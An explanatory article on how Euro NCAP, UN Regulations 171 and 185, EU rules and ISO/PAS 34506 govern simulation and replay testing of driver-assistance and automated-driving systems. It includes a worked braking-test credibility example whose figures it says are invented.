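Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but its 2026 scheme has more precise rules for simulation than Regulation No. 171. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025) starts from a grid for each scenario. The one for a stationary car combines five speeds, from 10 to 50 km/h, with seven sideways positions. The procedure has four steps:

1. The manufacturer compares simulated and physical tests for certain cells of the grid, including the extreme ones.
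2. It uses the simulation to predict the result in the other cells.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells at random and tests them physically.
4. Software on Euro NCAP's server compares the results. At least 75 per cent of these tests must meet the criteria, or Euro NCAP rejects the simulation for that group of scenarios.

Random selection is the best part of this procedure, because the manufacturer can't prepare only the cells that will be checked. But with only a few spot checks, the result depends considerably on luck. If Euro NCAP tested eight cells, a simulation that meets the criteria in only 60 per cent of all cells would still have a 32 per cent chance of acceptance.

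The simulation may assume "perfect perception", meaning that the function receives every object in the sensors' idealised field of view, with no doubt that it exists. This assumption has the same weakness as Volkswagen's object lists. If a camera recognises the dummy late, the test results will contradict the prediction only when the delay occurs in one of the physically tested cells.

One criterion compares the shape of the real and simulated deceleration curves after shifting them so that braking begins at the same moment, which hides any error in when the simulated car starts to brake. In the standard tests, separate limits on timing, distance and impact speed catch this error. For the extended range of tests, the March 2025 version requires only the curve comparison, so a simulation could qualify even if it brakes at the wrong time.

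Euro NCAP has also added variations, which it calls robustness layers, to its crash-avoidance tests. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* explains that it did so because a system tuned to narrow test conditions can score well but do worse under small, realistic changes. Volkswagen's simulations showed such an effect in 2015, when a difference of 0.4 km/h determined whether a simulated car touched the target. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) lists speed and initial position among the conditions varied for frontal collisions.

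Since 2026, Euro NCAP has tested on public roads whether cars show the correct speed limit, according to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026). CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing* reports that long road drives will cover other assistance functions from 2029. These drives should show how often a function irritates or surprises its driver, but they will include few emergencies.

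### One braking test through a credibility assessment

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to show that its car, travelling at 50 km/h, brakes for a stationary car in various lateral positions. The steps below follow the annex to Regulation No. 171, but the figures are invented.

1. **State the purpose and the limits.** The simulation supplies an object list, so the manufacturer claims only that the decision and the brakes work, on a dry road and once the sensors have detected the target. Night and rain are outside the claim.
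2. **Judge how much depends on the result.** If the simulation is wrong, cars could hit obstacles that they were supposed to avoid, and the simulated runs take the place of track tests. Both answers point to a full assessment.
3. **Record versions and data.** Engineers note which software produced each result, which measurements they used to adjust the brake model, and who was trained to do it. They should keep other track runs for the later comparison, which Volvo's engineers didn't do with their sensor range.
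4. **Look for errors in the calculation.** With a constant deceleration of 9 m/s², the car needs 10.7 metres to stop, and the simulator has to reproduce this. Engineers also shorten the time step until the result stops changing. In a step of 40 milliseconds, the car moves 56 centimetres.
5. **Find the inputs that matter most.** A brake delay that is 0.05 seconds longer adds 0.7 metres to the stopping distance. Reducing the deceleration from 9 to 8.5 m/s² adds 0.6 metres. Engineers therefore have to measure both carefully.
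6. **Compare with the track.** The regulation leaves the tolerances to the manufacturer, which could borrow Euro NCAP's. In one pair of runs, with a brake delay of 0.2 seconds, the results might be:

| | Track | Simulation | Difference | Euro NCAP's tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision when braking is triggered | 0.97 s | 1.04 s | 0.07 s | 0.2 s |
| Remaining distance | 0 m | 0.9 m | 0.9 m | 1.0 m |
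| Impact speed | 0.9 m/s | 0 m/s | 0.9 m/s | 1.0 m/s |

All three differences are within tolerance, even though only the real car touched the target. Euro NCAP marked these tolerances as provisional in 2025, and no tolerance above zero could rule out such cases. A manufacturer can deal with such cases in the next step.

7. **Add a safety margin.** Suppose many pairs of runs show that the simulated car stops 0.5 metres further from the target on average, and that this difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the simulated car has to stop at least 0.5 + 1.64 × 0.3 = 1.0 metre short for a 95 per cent chance that the real one stops too. The simulated run in the table, at 0.9 metres, would not count as a pass.
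8. **Let the assessor check.** The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook". The assessor audits it, may run tests on the complete simulation, and can ask for virtual or physical tests to be repeated if their results disagree.

The assessment applies only to the claim in the first step. The engineers need new evidence, starting with the camera, to support a later claim that the car brakes for stationary vehicles at night.

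### Rules for automated driving

The UN's newest rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, apply to automated driving. The UN vehicle forum adopted them as two texts in June 2026 because countries belong to different treaties and certify vehicles in different ways. Both require the manufacturer to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. An approval authority reviews the safety case under No. 185, and a designated assessor reviews it under the global regulation (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

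The rules use a safety case instead of a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The general standard, UNECE says in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, is that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

Virtual, track and real-world tests must together support the safety case. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, quotes the relevant paragraph. Assessors check whether "the combined coverage of the testing results from all pillars" is sufficient for the manufacturer's claims. Coverage here means how fully the tests represent the conditions in which the system may drive, including those at the edge of its permitted range. It can also mean the abilities the system has demonstrated.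 The manufacturer proposes the method, measure and target.

Suppose a manufacturer divides the conditions for meeting a stopped car into five speed ranges and four kinds of lighting, which makes 20 combinations, and simulates all of them. The assessor then finds that nobody has compared the simulator with reality on unlit roads, so the simulated results for the five unlit combinations do not count. If track tests cover two of these, the manufacturer has to test the other three or stop the system from driving in those conditions.

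The percentage covered also depends on how finely the manufacturer divides the conditions. If it had treated all lighting as one category, the same tests would have covered everything. An assessor therefore has to examine the categories as well as the percentage.

A European Commission proposal to clarify No. 185, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would allow assessors to run confirmatory tests in simulation, as long as the tests stay within the simulator's proven scope. This would save time, but if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, its errors will also affect the assessor's results.

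### A regulation that is still a draft

The forum voted for No. 185 in June 2026, but it isn't yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the regulation counts as adopted and would enter into force that day. The earliest possible date is therefore the end of January 2027, although UN News expected it to take effect a month after the vote. A country that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force, won't be bound by it on that date.

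The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, travel a fixed route between two points, or park themselves. It is narrower than No. 185 but more specific, because it sets parameters for the traffic scenarios that manufacturers and authorities have to use. It also provides criteria for judging the manufacturer's results, particularly those from simulation. The regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in comparable service.

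The EU originally limited such vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type and year. The European Commission's amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), made unlimited numbers possible for self-parking vehicles and added tests for them. In one test, testers place an object behind a curve or at the end of a ramp, and the vehicle has to stop. The object is the size of the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. Such tests are practical because self-parking vehicles may drive at no more than 30 km/h. At motorway speed, manufacturers depend much more on simulation.

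### Three levels of qualification

Manufacturers and authorities now have a common method for judging simulators. *ISO/PAS 34506:2026*, published by the International Organization for Standardization, applies to automated driving and can support an application under No. 185 without replacing the regulation's own requirements. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes its three levels of qualification, which can be applied to the braking example:

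- **Performance:** Do the simulated car's braking and stopping point agree with track tests?
- **Development:** Did the engineers control versions, check the code and document where the brake data came from?
- **Use:** Does the person running the test know that the simulation says nothing about night driving, and stay within its limits?

A simulator can do well on one level and badly on another. Volvo's comparison with the test track mostly assessed performance. Using the same simulator to claim that a camera recognises pedestrians in fog would be a failure of use, even if its results closely matched those from the track.

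Wayve, which contributed to the standard, hopes future versions will cover the latest simulation methods. A single qualification for the whole simulator would be less meaningful for generative models like Wayve's GAIA-3, because they are hard to check in rare scenes.

### Where replay belongs

Replay is hard to classify as physical or simulated testing because it uses real sensor data but the car isn't driving. The annex to Regulation No. 171 classes open-loop testing, including shadow mode, as a virtual approach. A manufacturer that submits replay results would therefore need a credibility assessment.

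However, the same annex defines virtual testing as testing with one or more simulation models, and a bench that feeds recorded video to a real control unit may contain hardly any. Much of the assessment, such as checking models of the road and the brakes, would then not apply. The credibility of replay depends instead on whether the recording camera is the same as the new car's, whether the data streams are synchronised, and whether engineers tuned the software on the recordings used to test it. The annex covers some of this under the quality and origin of data, but the manufacturer has to work out the rest.

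In Euro NCAP's virtual tests, replay can't replace the simulation. The manufacturer must supply the car's movement after braking begins and the remaining distance or impact speed, and an open-loop recording contains none of these. A manufacturer could still use replay to find out how late its camera recognises the dummy, and so whether perfect perception is a reasonable assumption.

Recordings can also help manufacturers develop scenarios under No. 185. Foretellix says manufacturers must use data-driven methods, among others, to identify and generate scenarios, and recorded traffic is an obvious source. Replay results would fit best among the virtual tests, because counting them as real-world tests would suggest that the system had driven those kilometres, when it had only processed recorded data. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving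 systems* explains that manufacturers have to show the credibility of simulation, track and road tests alike, so the classification matters less than it otherwise might.

The EU's recitals mention virtual toolchains but not replay. The three ISO levels suit a replay bench reasonably well. They cover whether the unit behaves as it did in the car, whether engineers built the bench properly, and whether they use it only for questions that open-loop testing can answer. None of these texts requires replay, even for showing that false activations are rare.

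### Too loose, or too costly?

The argument that the rules are too loose starts with their design. In March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the two UN texts on automated driving told the vehicle forum that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reproduces the co-chair's report. It also records China's view that more work is needed and China's plan for a national regulation with additional, more detailed provisions.

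The drafters had good reason to avoid a fixed list of tests. Manufacturers may tune their systems to such a list, as Euro NCAP found, and no list could cover everything an automated vehicle may meet. But without fixed criteria, much depends on the assessor's skill. Regulation No. 171 also recommends that assessors not replace the manufacturer's judgement of its simulation staff's competence with their own.

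Regulators know the requirements for simulation are unfinished. France reported on a workshop in May 2026 about common rules for virtual testing in all UN vehicle regulations. Most participants wanted to base these rules on the new text for automated driving. They still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need (GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026)), which are the points the braking example depended on most.

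Complaints about cost come mainly from companies that sell software for meeting the rules. Applied Intuition's *Navigating DCAS Regulations* (2025) says Regulation No. 171 poses critical challenges for carmakers and forces them to rethink their tools. Foretellix says No. 185 requires purpose-built software. Neither company gives a cost figure.

For a credibility assessment, a manufacturer still has to run paired tests, document every version and train its staff, and a small company has fewer products over which to spread the expense. Regulation No. 171 reduces the burden by letting manufacturers reuse results from earlier assessments and by not requiring a full assessment for simulation models whose errors would do little harm. A manufacturer of driver-assistance systems can also avoid the assessment by not submitting simulated results, but it then has to persuade the authority with physical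 tests and other evidence, which may be harder to obtain for rare dangers.
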